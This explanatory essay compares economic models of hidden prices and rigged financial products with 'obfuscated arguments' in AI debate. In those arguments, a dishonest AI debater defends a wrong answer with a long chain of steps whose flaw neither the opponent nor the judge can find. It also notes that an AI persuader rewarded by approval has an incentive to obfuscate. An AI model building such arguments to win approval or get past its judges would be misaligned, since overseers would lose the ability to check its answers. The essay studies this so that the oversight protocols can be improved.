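# Where models of consumer obfuscation break down as analogues of obfuscated arguments in AI debate

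## Hidden prices and hidden flaws: the two settings

Obfuscation means making a price, a quality or a flaw harder for other people to find. A shop obfuscates when it sells a printer for very little without mentioning that the ink will cost the buyer several times as much as the printer over the years. In a debate between two AI systems, one of them can do something that looks similar by defending a wrong answer with an argument of several hundred steps, nearly all of them true. Neither its opponent nor the person judging the debate can find the step that fails.

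Economists have a well-developed theory of how shops hide prices. AI safety researchers, who want AI systems to answer honestly even when people can't check the answers, have a much newer theory of how arguments can hide flaws. How much they can borrow from the economists depends on how the two settings differ. One difference is that a shop knows what its printer ink costs, while an AI system defending a wrong answer may not know which of its own steps is false.

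### Obfuscation in markets

The printer example comes from Gabaix and Laibson (2006), *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. A shrouded attribute is a product feature that the seller hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. For example, a printer maker could state the price of ink in one line on the box.

Sellers can also add features so that comparing products takes more time and trouble, a practice that *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025) studies. A mattress maker can give the same mattress a different model number at every retailer so that shoppers can't match the prices. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) uses a more abstract model, in which the firm directly chooses how hard its product information is to process and the buyer decides how much effort is worth making. In each of these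 cases, the seller knows what it is hiding, or could look it up, and a patient enough buyer could usually find it.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People can show a system how to do some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can tell when the system has done them well. Debate is meant for harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Under the proposal, a second system points out the flaw, the first replies, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

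In the basic protocol, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each system is trained to maximise its chance of winning. The honest debater is the one defending the correct answer and the dishonest debater is the one defending an incorrect answer, though the original proposal doesn't require the two to disagree.

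A debate stays short because the debaters follow one line of dispute and ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. The opponent asks how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks the debater to split that range in half again. After about twenty halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Each smaller claim along the way is called a step, or subclaim.

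All of this depends on the opponent being able to say which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. They also prove that, with optimal play, a judge who can perform only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

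### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can feasibly find the false step, though both know that the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described such arguments in *Debate update* (2020) after watching people produce them in debates about physics problems. Only a few steps are false, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by searching. The honest debater can say only that every step has some small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the other side's critic *should* have found a flaw if there were one. The dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is, by using subclaims that look, to both sides, about as likely to be true as false.

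A correct argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. It can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can claim that it contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would about the obfuscated argument. Checking a random step rarely helps the judge tell them apart, because every step of the correct argument is sound and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

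In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a debater says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the literature, 50 of the 99 relevant papers, supports it. If one of the 50 is wrong, the majority goes the other way. A critic who checks one of the 50 at random has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the wrong one. If each paper's correctness depends just as delicately on 50 further claims, and each of those on 50 more, the chance of finding the error by guessing falls to 1 in 125,000.

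In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as one where the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater has to solve an intractable problem to win. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), this lets a dishonest debater force a draw under the older protocols. Even a draw is a problem, because a system that can draw with a wrong answer has little incentive to learn to give the right one.

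### Four ideas from economics

**Unravelling** is the result that informed sellers reveal everything when buyers assume the worst of silence and sellers can prove their claims. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five sellers have one jar of honey each, worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. Buyers cannot tell the jars apart, but each seller can prove his jar's value by showing a laboratory certificate, at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $30, so the owners of the $40 and $50 jars do better by showing their certificates. The remaining jars are worth $20 on average, so the owner of the $30 jar shows his certificate too. That lowers the average to $15, so the owner of the $20 jar does the same, and buyers can infer that the last jar is worth $10.

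The result holds only if sellers know what they have and can prove it. Without certificates, every seller will say $50, and buyers will ignore all five. If some sellers have never had their honey tested, a seller may be silent because he has nothing to show, and buyers can no longer safely assume the worst. The result also requires buyers to infer the worst from silence when they should, and in Gabaix and Laibson's model, hidden prices survive only because some buyers fail to do this.

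Economists writing about AI have started to use the same assumption about evidence. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI agent that can hide a capability but cannot fake one, much as a honey seller can withhold a certificate but cannot forge it. In a debate, the nearest thing to a certificate is a false step that a debater can name and the judge can then check, but nobody can name that step when the argument is obfuscated.

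**The market for lemons** is George Akerlof's 1970 account of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods but cannot prove it. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car.) Suppose half the used cars in a town are good. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,500. Owners of good cars refuse, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price drops to $5,000. Each good car that goes unsold means a lost gain of $2,000, the difference between what it is worth to a buyer and to its owner.

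Similarly, a judge who has met a few obfuscated arguments could come to distrust all long arguments, and correct ones would then lose too. The parallel is closer than it first looks, because the dishonest debater, like the seller of a lemon, knows that what it is offering is bad. But it doesn't know which step of its argument is flawed, so even if it had a reason to admit that its answer is wrong, it could not show the judge where the error is.

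A game is **zero-sum** when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum, but selling a car is not, because if the good car above sells for $9,000, the owner and buyer each gain $1,000. Debate is designed to be zero-sum. In the formal version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the judging procedure gives one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other debater the negative of that score. A debater who can expose a flaw in the opposing argument therefore always has a reason to do so, unlike some rival shops. The game is zero-sum only between the debaters, since neither score includes the judge's loss from picking the wrong winner.

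An **outside option** is what a party gets by refusing to deal. Someone who can get all her printing done at a copy shop for $60 a year won't buy a printer that she expects to cost more than that, including ink. She may be badly wrong about the price of ink, but the copy shop still limits what the seller can make from a buyer who suspects the worst. The judge in a basic debate has no outside option and must name a winner. Irving and colleagues do want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and shows why, but that debater must still win the point against an opponent, and the judge must still choose between them.

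### Lacking a fact and being unable to compute it

The buyer of the printer lacks a short fact that somebody else has, and requiring shops to print it on the box would fix the problem. A judge facing an obfuscated argument may lack no facts at all. The judge and both debaters may all see every line of the argument and still be unable to find the false step, just as anyone can read the digits of a very long number without being able to work out its prime factors. A disclosure rule does not help here, because nobody is withholding a fact that would reveal the flaw. When two parties differ in what they can feasibly work out, rather than in which facts they have, the difference is called computational asymmetry.

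The first debate experiment shows how easy it is to substitute one of these for the other. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 such systems mostly did not exist, so they gave the debaters extra information instead. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by the debaters, one of whom had to commit in advance to a particular false label. This is decent evidence that debate can bring out facts the judge is missing. It is very little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater who can see the whole digit can find a telling pixel with a modest search.

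### The invitation to economists, and four questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has asked economists to work on problems of this kind through the Alignment Project, an international research fund launched in July 2025. The fund's agenda for economists, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists models of verifiable disclosure, including Milgrom's, alongside models of persuasion and of cheap talk (statements anyone can make freely, without proof). It asks how an AI system's best choice of what to reveal interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. It also asks whether other models of bounded rationality (limited reasoning ability) would predict different behaviour in debate from the models researchers now use, which are based on computing limits.

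The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have taken up the offer, and are among the first 60 grantees in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026. The paper they wrote with Andrew Koh under that grant works through five examples, including an AI that deliberately underperforms in tests and a weak AI that supervises a strong one. None of the five is a debate protocol of the kind described above.

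As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between consumer obfuscation and obfuscated arguments. The agenda does not mention consumer obfuscation, and Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues each place their recent debate paper within complexity theory and machine learning. The comparison here is therefore original analysis, and no existing literature supports it as a whole. It applies four questions to each case, in which "the checker" means the buyer in a market and the judge in a debate.

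| Question | Cheap printer, dear ink | Obfuscated argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows where the flaw is? | The seller | Neither debater, though both know the conclusion is wrong |
| Who can prove it? | The seller, or anyone who looks up the price | Nobody, short of an infeasible search |
| Who gains if it is exposed? | Buyers who would have overpaid; a rival shop only in some cases | The honest debater, who wins |
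| What can the checker do besides accept? | Walk away or buy elsewhere | Find for the other side |

Knowing and proving get separate rows because someone can know a thing without being able to prove it. A mechanic may be sure from the sound of an engine that it is about to fail but have no evidence to show the owner. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest debater in the same position. It has seen enough physics problems to tell that an argument takes a suspicious route, but it has no way to pass that experience on to the judge.

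## Hotel add-ons and slow price quotes: the seller knows and could tell

In the simplest market models, the seller knows the hidden price and could state it at almost no cost, and so could a rival. Nobody is in the position of the honest debater who is sure that an argument is wrong but can't show where. Some economists expected such disclosure to stop sellers from hiding prices. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could win customers by charging a fair price for supplies and spare parts and telling buyers that its products were cheaper overall.

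Yet hidden prices are common. Robert Hall reported in 2003 that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Gabaix and Laibson found that Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about that printer. Their model explains why a competitor may have no reason to point out a hidden cost.

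### A hotel and its transparent rival

The main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. During the stay, a guest also spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost Hilton nothing. No guest thinks about these add-ons when booking. Competition pushes Hilton's revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80 and collects the other $20 later.

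A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, gives the add-ons away, and advertises to warn travellers about Hilton's charges. If the advertisements are free and every traveller reads and understands them, each traveller can avoid Hilton's charges by, say, bringing a mobile phone or taking taxis instead of renting a car that she would have to park. This costs her $10 in inconvenience. A stay at Hilton then costs her $90 in all, compared with $100 at Transparent, so she books with Hilton.

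The campaign saves the traveller $10 and hurts Hilton, which now supplies a $100 room for $80 and sells her nothing else. Transparent gets no new customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. A buyer who learns to see the hidden price becomes less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught her. Hilton can't turn such guests away, because it can't tell them apart from other guests when they book.

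Hilton also has no excess profit that Transparent could compete away, because competition has already made it pass the $20 on to guests through a lower room price. Sarver (2024), in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, shows that this lack of excess profit is enough to remove the reason to expose the charges. Even if guests couldn't avoid the add-ons, Transparent would have to match Hilton's total of $100 and could only break even.

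### How many buyers must overlook the price

The full model has three stages. First, each firm sets prices for the main product and the add-on, and decides whether to reveal the add-on price, which it can do for free. Next, buyers choose a firm, and anyone who expects an expensive add-on can make an effort in advance to avoid needing it. Finally, buyers see the add-on price, and those who have made no other arrangements pay it.

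Buyers are either sophisticated or myopic. Sophisticated buyers take the add-on into account even when its price is hidden, and they correctly assume that a hidden price is high. If all buyers were sophisticated, every firm would end up revealing its prices, a result known as unravelling. Myopic buyers consider the add-on only if some firm reveals it, and some of them don't notice even then.

Whether hiding survives depends on the share of myopic buyers, α. Let m be the most a hotel can charge for the add-ons, and e the cost of avoiding them in advance. A hotel that hides its add-on price charges m, but only myopic guests pay it, so the hotel collects an average of αm per guest. Each room costs the hotel $100 to provide, and competition lowers the room price to 100 − αm. An informed guest can stay there and avoid the add-ons at a total cost of 100 − αm + e. Transparent cannot charge her more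 than that for a room that also costs $100 to provide, so the most it can earn from her is e − αm. This is positive only if α is below e/m, which in the hotel example is 10/20, or one half.

Sarver works through the cases in which 75% and 25% of guests are myopic. The same formula gives the other two rows here.

| Share of myopic guests | Hilton's room price | Total paid by a myopic guest | Cost to an informed guest, with inconvenience | Transparent's best profit per informed guest |
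| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | −$10 |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | −$5 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | just under $5 |

In the last row, Transparent can charge $95 for the room and openly charge $9 for the add-ons. An informed guest then pays $104 there instead of bearing a cost of $105 at Hilton, and Transparent earns $4. The hotels therefore stop hiding the add-on price, and both end up charging $90 for the room and an advertised $10 for the add-ons.

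For printers, Hall's 3% suggests that α is about 0.97. If so, firms can keep hiding the price of ink unless avoiding the ink costs nearly as much as buying it. But Gabaix and Laibson caution that buyers' ignorance alone doesn't prove that firms are hiding anything, since some prices are hard to find for other reasons. Hiding also isn't inevitable when the share of unaware customers is above the threshold. If the other hotels already advertise their add-on prices and few guests remain unaware, a hotel may do just as well by advertising its own.

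Hiding add-on prices is wasteful as well as unfair to myopic guests. The add-ons cost Hilton nothing to provide, yet sophisticated guests each put in $10 worth of effort to avoid them. With 75% of guests myopic, the waste averages $2.50 per guest. If a consumer group's campaign cut the myopic share to 60%, the average waste would rise to $4, although each newly informed guest would be better off. The waste disappears only if the myopic share falls below half and the hotels start to reveal their prices.

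### The same exposure in a debate

In a debate, the opponent is in Transparent's position, except that the rules reward it for exposing the flaw. In the simplest scoring, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. If the judge is about to accept a flawed argument, the opponent can raise its score from −1 to +1 by pointing out the flaw and convincing the judge. This gain of 2 comes entirely from the other debater.

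| | Transparent | Opponent who knows the flaw | Opponent facing an obfuscated argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from silence | $0 | −1 | −1 |
| Payoff from exposing the flaw | $0 | +1 | +1 |
| Can it expose the flaw? | Yes, with an advertisement | Yes, in a sentence or two | No, short of an infeasible search |

In the hotel market, a competitor could expose the add-ons but wouldn't profit from doing so. Debate already rewards an opponent for exposing the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but the opponent can't find it. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Suppose a consumer agency fined Hilton $20 for each guest who booked without knowing about the add-ons, and paid the money to whichever competitor had reported the charges. Transparent would report them at once. A larger reward in debate wouldn't help, because the opponent still couldn't find the false step.

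The contrast also holds when the listener is inattentive. In the hotel model, exposing add-on prices is unprofitable whether the advertisements reach nearly all myopic guests or only a few. In a debate, if the judge accepts a valid objection with probability q and otherwise sticks to the wrong verdict, the opponent's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from objecting and −1 from staying silent. Objecting is better whenever q is above zero, so the opponent should object even if it expects the judge to miss the point nine times in ten.

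### Debates that the hotel model fits

Some debates resemble the hotel market in what each side knows, because the judge overlooks a flaw that a debater knows about and could point out in a sentence. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought about the passport, much as a hotel guest does not think about parking. Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge may not have known either. Each fact is easy to state, and the debater who benefits from it has a reason to state it.

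Barnes and Christiano saw several tactics of this type in their experiments. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. They made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. They also combined true claims in misleading ways.

Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response. Under the new format, each debater lists its claims, the other may object, and the debate moves on to one of the disputed claims. They also added a form of cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has since turned to, so it can't adapt its answers. A dishonest debater must therefore commit to the details early or risk contradicting itself. This is close to making a hotel print its parking fee in the advertisement,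 and both measures work because the party being questioned has an answer to give. The new rules did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a copy of the dishonest debater could answer every question sincerely and still not reveal which step is false.

How well the hotel model fits also depends on the kind of debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports free-text debates in which debaters quoted evidence and the judge could respond between turns. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem. When a dispute is about what a text says, an opponent can often answer a false claim with a quotation, so the hotel model is a reasonable guide to what each side knows. But judges could not always settle whether a debater had lied, so q is below one in such debates. The experiment does not show whether obfuscated arguments would become an obstacle on harder questions.

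For the model to fit, the opponent must also know the flaw or be able to look it up, as Transparent can by reading Hilton's price list. If only the dishonest debater knows which step is false, the opponent still has a reason to expose it but may again have no way to do so.

### Slow quotes for rational buyers

Gabaix and Laibson's explanation depends on myopic buyers. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, show that firms can gain from obfuscation even when every buyer is rational. In their model, several firms sell the same product. Some buyers learn all the prices without effort, while others must spend time at each firm to get a quote. Part of that time is unavoidable, such as the drive to the shop. The firm chooses the rest, for example by telling its salespeople to talk longer before naming a price. Buyers know roughly what the average delay is, but they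 discover how slow a particular firm is only once they are there.

The main version assumes that each extra hour of shopping is more unpleasant than the last. Suppose a mattress buyer would pay $10 to avoid the first hour, $30 to avoid the second and $50 to avoid the third, and that a quote normally takes an hour. After one quote, she will get another only if she expects it to save her at least $30. If the first shop stretches her visit to two hours, another quote will take up her third hour, so she will get one only if she expects to save at least $50. A shop that was already charging as much as it could without losing her can now add $20 to the price.

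Every firm at the top of the price range has an incentive to raise its price and slow its quotes a little, so the highest price rises to what a monopolist would charge. This happens even if each hour of shopping is only slightly more burdensome than the last. Buyers are worse off because they spend more time shopping and pay higher prices.

In a second version, each hour of shopping is equally burdensome, but buyers are unsure how long quotes usually take. Someone whose first building contractor takes weeks to prepare a bid will expect the next one to be slow too, and may not ask for a second bid.

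Two further results matter for the comparison with debate. First, obfuscation offsets faster search. If a new website cuts the unavoidable part of the search time, firms add enough delay to keep buyers from comparing, and the spread of prices does not change. This holds when delay costs the firm nothing and buyers are willing to shop at all. Second, firms in this model obfuscate because they compete. A monopolist has no reason to, since buyers have no competitor to visit next and wasting their time would only discourage them from coming in.

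### Memory modules on a price comparison site

The best evidence on easier search comes from *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009), a study of small online retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch. The site listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison collected prices every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 and obtained sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the retail websites.

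Pricewatch made comparison easy, and buyers of the cheapest, low-quality modules were extremely sensitive to price. Across four product categories, the estimated price elasticity of demand for these modules ranged from −17.4 to −33.1, so a 1% price increase cut sales by very roughly 17% to 33%. For one common type of module, a website that fell from first to seventh on the list lost 83% of its low-quality sales.

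Retailers responded by making listed prices a poor guide to what buyers would pay. At one stage, it was not unusual for them to list a module for $1 and add $40 for shipping at the checkout. Pricewatch then capped the standard shipping fee at $11 and displayed shipping charges beside the prices. Some retailers left the shipping column blank, and one warned that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later started ranking offers by price including shipping, which seemed to work, at least for buyers content with standard shipping.

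Other tactics were harder to stop. Retailers advertised a poor module with no warranty and a 20% charge on returns, then designed their websites to persuade visitors to buy a better one. Sales records suggest that this worked. A retailer's place on the list depended only on the price of its low-quality module, but dropping from first to seventh also reduced its sales of medium-quality modules by 66% and of high-quality ones by 51%. Buyers were apparently using the list to choose a shop and then buying a better module there.

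A comparison of the firm's two websites supports this reading. Both sold the same products, yet people buying better modules tended to choose whichever site was higher on the low-quality list. They would have had no reason to do this if they had checked both sites' prices for the better modules.

With buyers so sensitive to price, a standard formula implies markups of only 3.6% to 6.3%, but the firm's average markups in the four categories were between 7.7% and 15.8%. It sold low-quality modules at close to cost and made about 24% to 27% on high-quality ones.

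Ellison and Ellison attribute much of the gap to the kind of customer a low price attracts. Low-quality modules made up 63% of the modules one site sold when it was first on the list for the larger modules, and 35% when it was tenth. A price cut therefore brings in mainly people who won't buy a better module, which makes cutting prices less attractive. After allowing for this, they predict markups of 8.3% to 12.8%, within two percentage points of the actual figure in three of the four categories.

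This is good evidence that sellers responded to easier search with obfuscation and that buyers' searches were incomplete. It is weaker evidence about how much obfuscation raised prices, because the records come from one firm in an unusual retail market, and nobody observed the same market without obfuscation. Ellison and Wolitzky say the findings are consistent with obfuscation offsetting the effect of easier search, but probably not completely.

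The retailers' position also resembled Transparent's. Any of them could have advertised a decent module on reasonable terms at a fair price, but the offer would have appeared below dozens of cheaper ones.

### Deeper arguments, faster judges and a lone persuader

Each hour that a shop adds to its price quote takes an extra hour of the buyer's time, but a debater can make an argument much harder to check with little extra effort. If every claim rests on ten others, an argument three layers deep has 1,000 claims at the bottom, and one six layers deep has a million. At a minute per claim, checking all the bottom claims would take about 17 hours for the three-layer argument and nearly two years without a break for the six-layer one.

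Because the debaters follow a single line of dispute, a dishonest debater can add a layer and lengthen the debate by only one round. This hardly affects an opponent who knows which claim to challenge, but one who has to guess now has ten times as many claims to choose from.

Buyers who expect the first quote to take too much time don't go shopping, which limits how much firms can obfuscate. A judge who must name a winner can't opt out in this way, so debaters don't face the same limit.

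Something like the offset result probably carries over to debate, where faster checking may achieve little if the debaters can respond with longer arguments. For example, if new tools let a judge check ten times as many claims in an hour, a dishonest debater could add one more layer to the argument and leave the judge with the same chance of finding the error. The mechanism differs, since a debate has no price that rises until the buyer is about to walk away.

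How much obfuscation achieves should depend on how hard the extra length is to produce. When obfuscation is costly for firms, as it is for a mattress seller who has to get manufacturers to relabel their products, Ellison and Wolitzky find that the highest price stays below the monopoly level in cases where firms need to obfuscate to keep their buyers. In debate, extra length seems easy to produce, since Barnes and Christiano's method for building obfuscated arguments requires only another plausible subclaim at each stage. They did introduce a small penalty for taking a debate deeper, to stop dishonest debaters from asking the same question again and again, but it falls on the debater who chooses which part to examine further. In an obfuscated argument, that may well be the honest debater looking for the flaw.

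The result about monopolists does not carry over to a lone persuader, an AI system that argues for its answer with no opponent. Such a system has a strong incentive to obfuscate if its reward depends on a person's approval. Barnes and Christiano warn that when nobody can check whether an answer is true, almost any reward system is likely to favour answers that sound plausible to the supervisor over answers that the AI believes are best.

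Ellison and Wolitzky's buyer always learns the price before paying, so a monopolist gains nothing by delaying her, whereas a supervisor may approve an argument without ever learning that it contains a flaw. Sarver's version of the hotel example, with a single hotel and only myopic guests, is a closer match. Guests value a room with add-ons at $120 and assume that the room price covers both. The hotel charges $120 for the room and another $20 for the add-ons, so each guest pays $140 for something worth $120 to her. If she had known about the extra charge in advance, the hotel could have charged her no more than $120 in total.

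Debate is meant to remove that gain by giving the persuader an opponent. It works if the opponent can find the flaw and get the judge to see it. When an argument is obfuscated, the persuader keeps the advantage it would have had with no opponent.

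## Bad assets planted in financial products: the seller holds a secret the buyer cannot compute

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a seller who publishes exactly how it put its products together, yet buyers still can't tell that it has rigged some of them. This is the market model closest to debate, because the buyer has the data and cannot work out what is wrong, whereas hotels and mattress shops keep a price from the buyer. The paper, by three computer scientists and an economist at Princeton, first circulated in 2009, when many people blamed such products for the financial crisis.

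### Pooled loans

The products are collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which a bank makes by pooling many loans and selling claims on the money they bring in. In an example from a shorter account of the work, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand if defaults are independent.

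Pooling also protects the buyer from what the bank knows. Suppose the bank has secretly learned that the default rate is 15%. The whole pool is worth $5 million less, but the buyer's share is worth only about $150,000 less, because the bank's own share takes most of the loss. Pooling therefore reduces the lemons problem, in which buyers offer low prices because they fear sellers are passing on their worst goods. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that selling a single pool in this way is the seller's best option.

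A large bank sells thousands of pools, however, and it decides which loans go into which pool.

### Rigging the pools

Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post about the paper, describes 1,000 products built from 1,000 asset classes. An asset class is a group of similar loans, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Suppose each product contains 100 loans from 100 different classes, and each loan has an even chance of defaulting. Each product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default. Usually about 50 default, so only about one product in 1,000 fails.

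Now suppose that 40 of the classes are lemons, in which every loan will default, and that only the bank knows which they are. If the bank assigns loans at random, each product gets about four lemons, and about three of the 1,000 products fail. But without adding any bad loans, the bank can put all 40 lemon classes into the same 100 products. Each of these then has 40 certain defaults and about 30 more among its other 60 loans, and about 88 of the 100 products fail.

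A much smaller share of lemons is enough to make a larger product fail, because the random variation in the number of defaults grows only with the square root of the number of loans. The number of lemons needed is a few times that square root. With 10,000 loans and a limit of 5,150 defaults, 600 lemons raise the chance of failure from about 0.1% to more than 99%. Arora and colleagues compare this to swinging a close election with a small bloc of voters.

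### Planted dense subgraphs

A buyer can draw the bank's portfolio as a graph, with a dot for each asset class, a dot for each product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. The model assumes the whole graph is public. Tampering puts more lines between the lemon classes and the rigged products than chance would produce. Such a cluster is called a dense subgraph, and it is "planted" if someone has added it to an otherwise random graph.

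The cluster in the example above would be easy to find. Two rigged products share about 44 classes, while two random products share about ten, and a computer can quickly compare all half a million pairs. A bank with many more lemon classes can avoid this by giving each rigged product a different selection of them. Two rigged products then share few more classes than two random ones, and only the cluster as a whole is unusual. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of classes, but there are more than 10^71 ways to choose 40 classes from 1,000.

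There are M products, each linked to D of the N asset classes. In the random version, every product's links are random. In the planted version, the seller secretly picks n classes and m products, and gives each of those products d links to the chosen classes and D − d random links. The planted dense subgraph problem, in the form used here, is to tell which version a given graph comes from.

Arora and colleagues assume that no algorithm can do this noticeably better than guessing if it runs in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. The assumption covers only clusters sparse enough that (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N, with some further conditions on the sizes. Above that limit, a buyer could detect the cluster by counting small loops in the graph. They based the conditions on what the best algorithms could do, including the one in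 *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010).

### What the cluster costs

Let n be the loss that the lemons would cause if buyers bought the loans directly. For products that pay either a fixed sum or nothing, the loss is roughly nN/(M√D) if buyers can rule out a planted cluster and n√(N/M) if they can't, where N is the number of classes, M is the number of products, and D is the number of loans in each product. If N is four times M and D is 1,600, the losses are a tenth of n and twice n, ignoring constant factors. The loss can be greater than n because one default too many cancels a product's entire payment.

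Products that lose value gradually, like the $80 million share above, never lose more than n in total, though buyers who can't detect the cluster still lose more than those who can. This gap is widest for products built from other fixed-payment products. Buyers with unlimited computing power lose almost nothing on these, while other buyers can lose nearly all of the promised payment.

Buyers who suspect tampering offer less, so sellers lose money. Arora and colleagues give an example, presented here in dollar amounts. A bank owns 1,000 asset classes, each worth $1 million if it is good and nothing if it is a lemon. Buyers know only that between 0 and 200 are lemons. The true number is 100, so the assets are worth $900 million. The bank needs cash and values each dollar's worth of assets at 90 cents, so it would gain $90 million by selling everything at its true value. But it has to keep some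 of the assets to convince buyers of their quality, so it loses part of that gain.

| What the bank sells | Gain it loses, out of $90 million |
| --- | --- |
| The loans themselves | $62 million |
| One pooled product | $10 million |
| Many products, to buyers with unlimited computing power | $23 million |
| Many products, to buyers with real computers | $85 million |

The last two rows depend on the range buyers expect for the products' total value. The paper assumes a range of $750–760 million if buyers can rule out tampering and $600–800 million if they can't. With those figures, selling many pooled products to real buyers is worse for the bank than selling the loans directly.

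An honest bank can't solve this by proving that it has planted nothing, because no one knows a short proof that a graph of this kind contains no dense cluster. An honest debater with a long, correct argument has the same problem.

### Objections, and results from 2026

Lipton (2009), in *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory*, raised three doubts. Real graphs might be small enough to search, an approximate method might be good enough, and planted clusters might be easier to find than the hardest cases. Keith Irwin, commenting on Princeton CITP's post, added that the paper gave no computing times for actual products.

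Arora replied to Lipton that computer scientists believe the approximate versions are hard too, but he agreed that there are probably ways around the difficulty at moderate sizes. He added that the pricing and rating methods then in use relied on random simulation, which would not find a cluster, and that the market was too opaque for buyers even to draw the graph. Barak conceded to Irwin that he and his coauthors had not thoroughly studied actual products, but said that their assumption concerns exactly the graphs that arise in the model, so it does not depend on rare hard cases.

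The objection about size is serious for real markets. In one of the paper's settings, each product contains N^0.3 loans, where N is the number of asset classes, and each rigged product has lemons equal to six times the square root of the number of loans it contains. A product can hold that many lemons only if there are more than about 150,000 asset classes. No direct evidence shows that banks hid clusters in this way, and the authors say that testing for this in historical data would be difficult. Size is less of an obstacle in debate, since extra layers of claims take so little effort to add.

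The assumption could also be false at any size. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the shorter account, notes that the assumption is less standard than the conjecture that P does not equal NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find). *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) invited readers to find a hidden cluster and warned that a clever algorithm could disprove the assumption at any time.

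*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) offers it some indirect support. Using a common but unproved method for predicting which statistical problems are hard, it finds that locating a planted dense subgraph takes an extremely long time in some ranges. However, its graphs have only one kind of dot, and locating a cluster can be harder than detecting that one exists.

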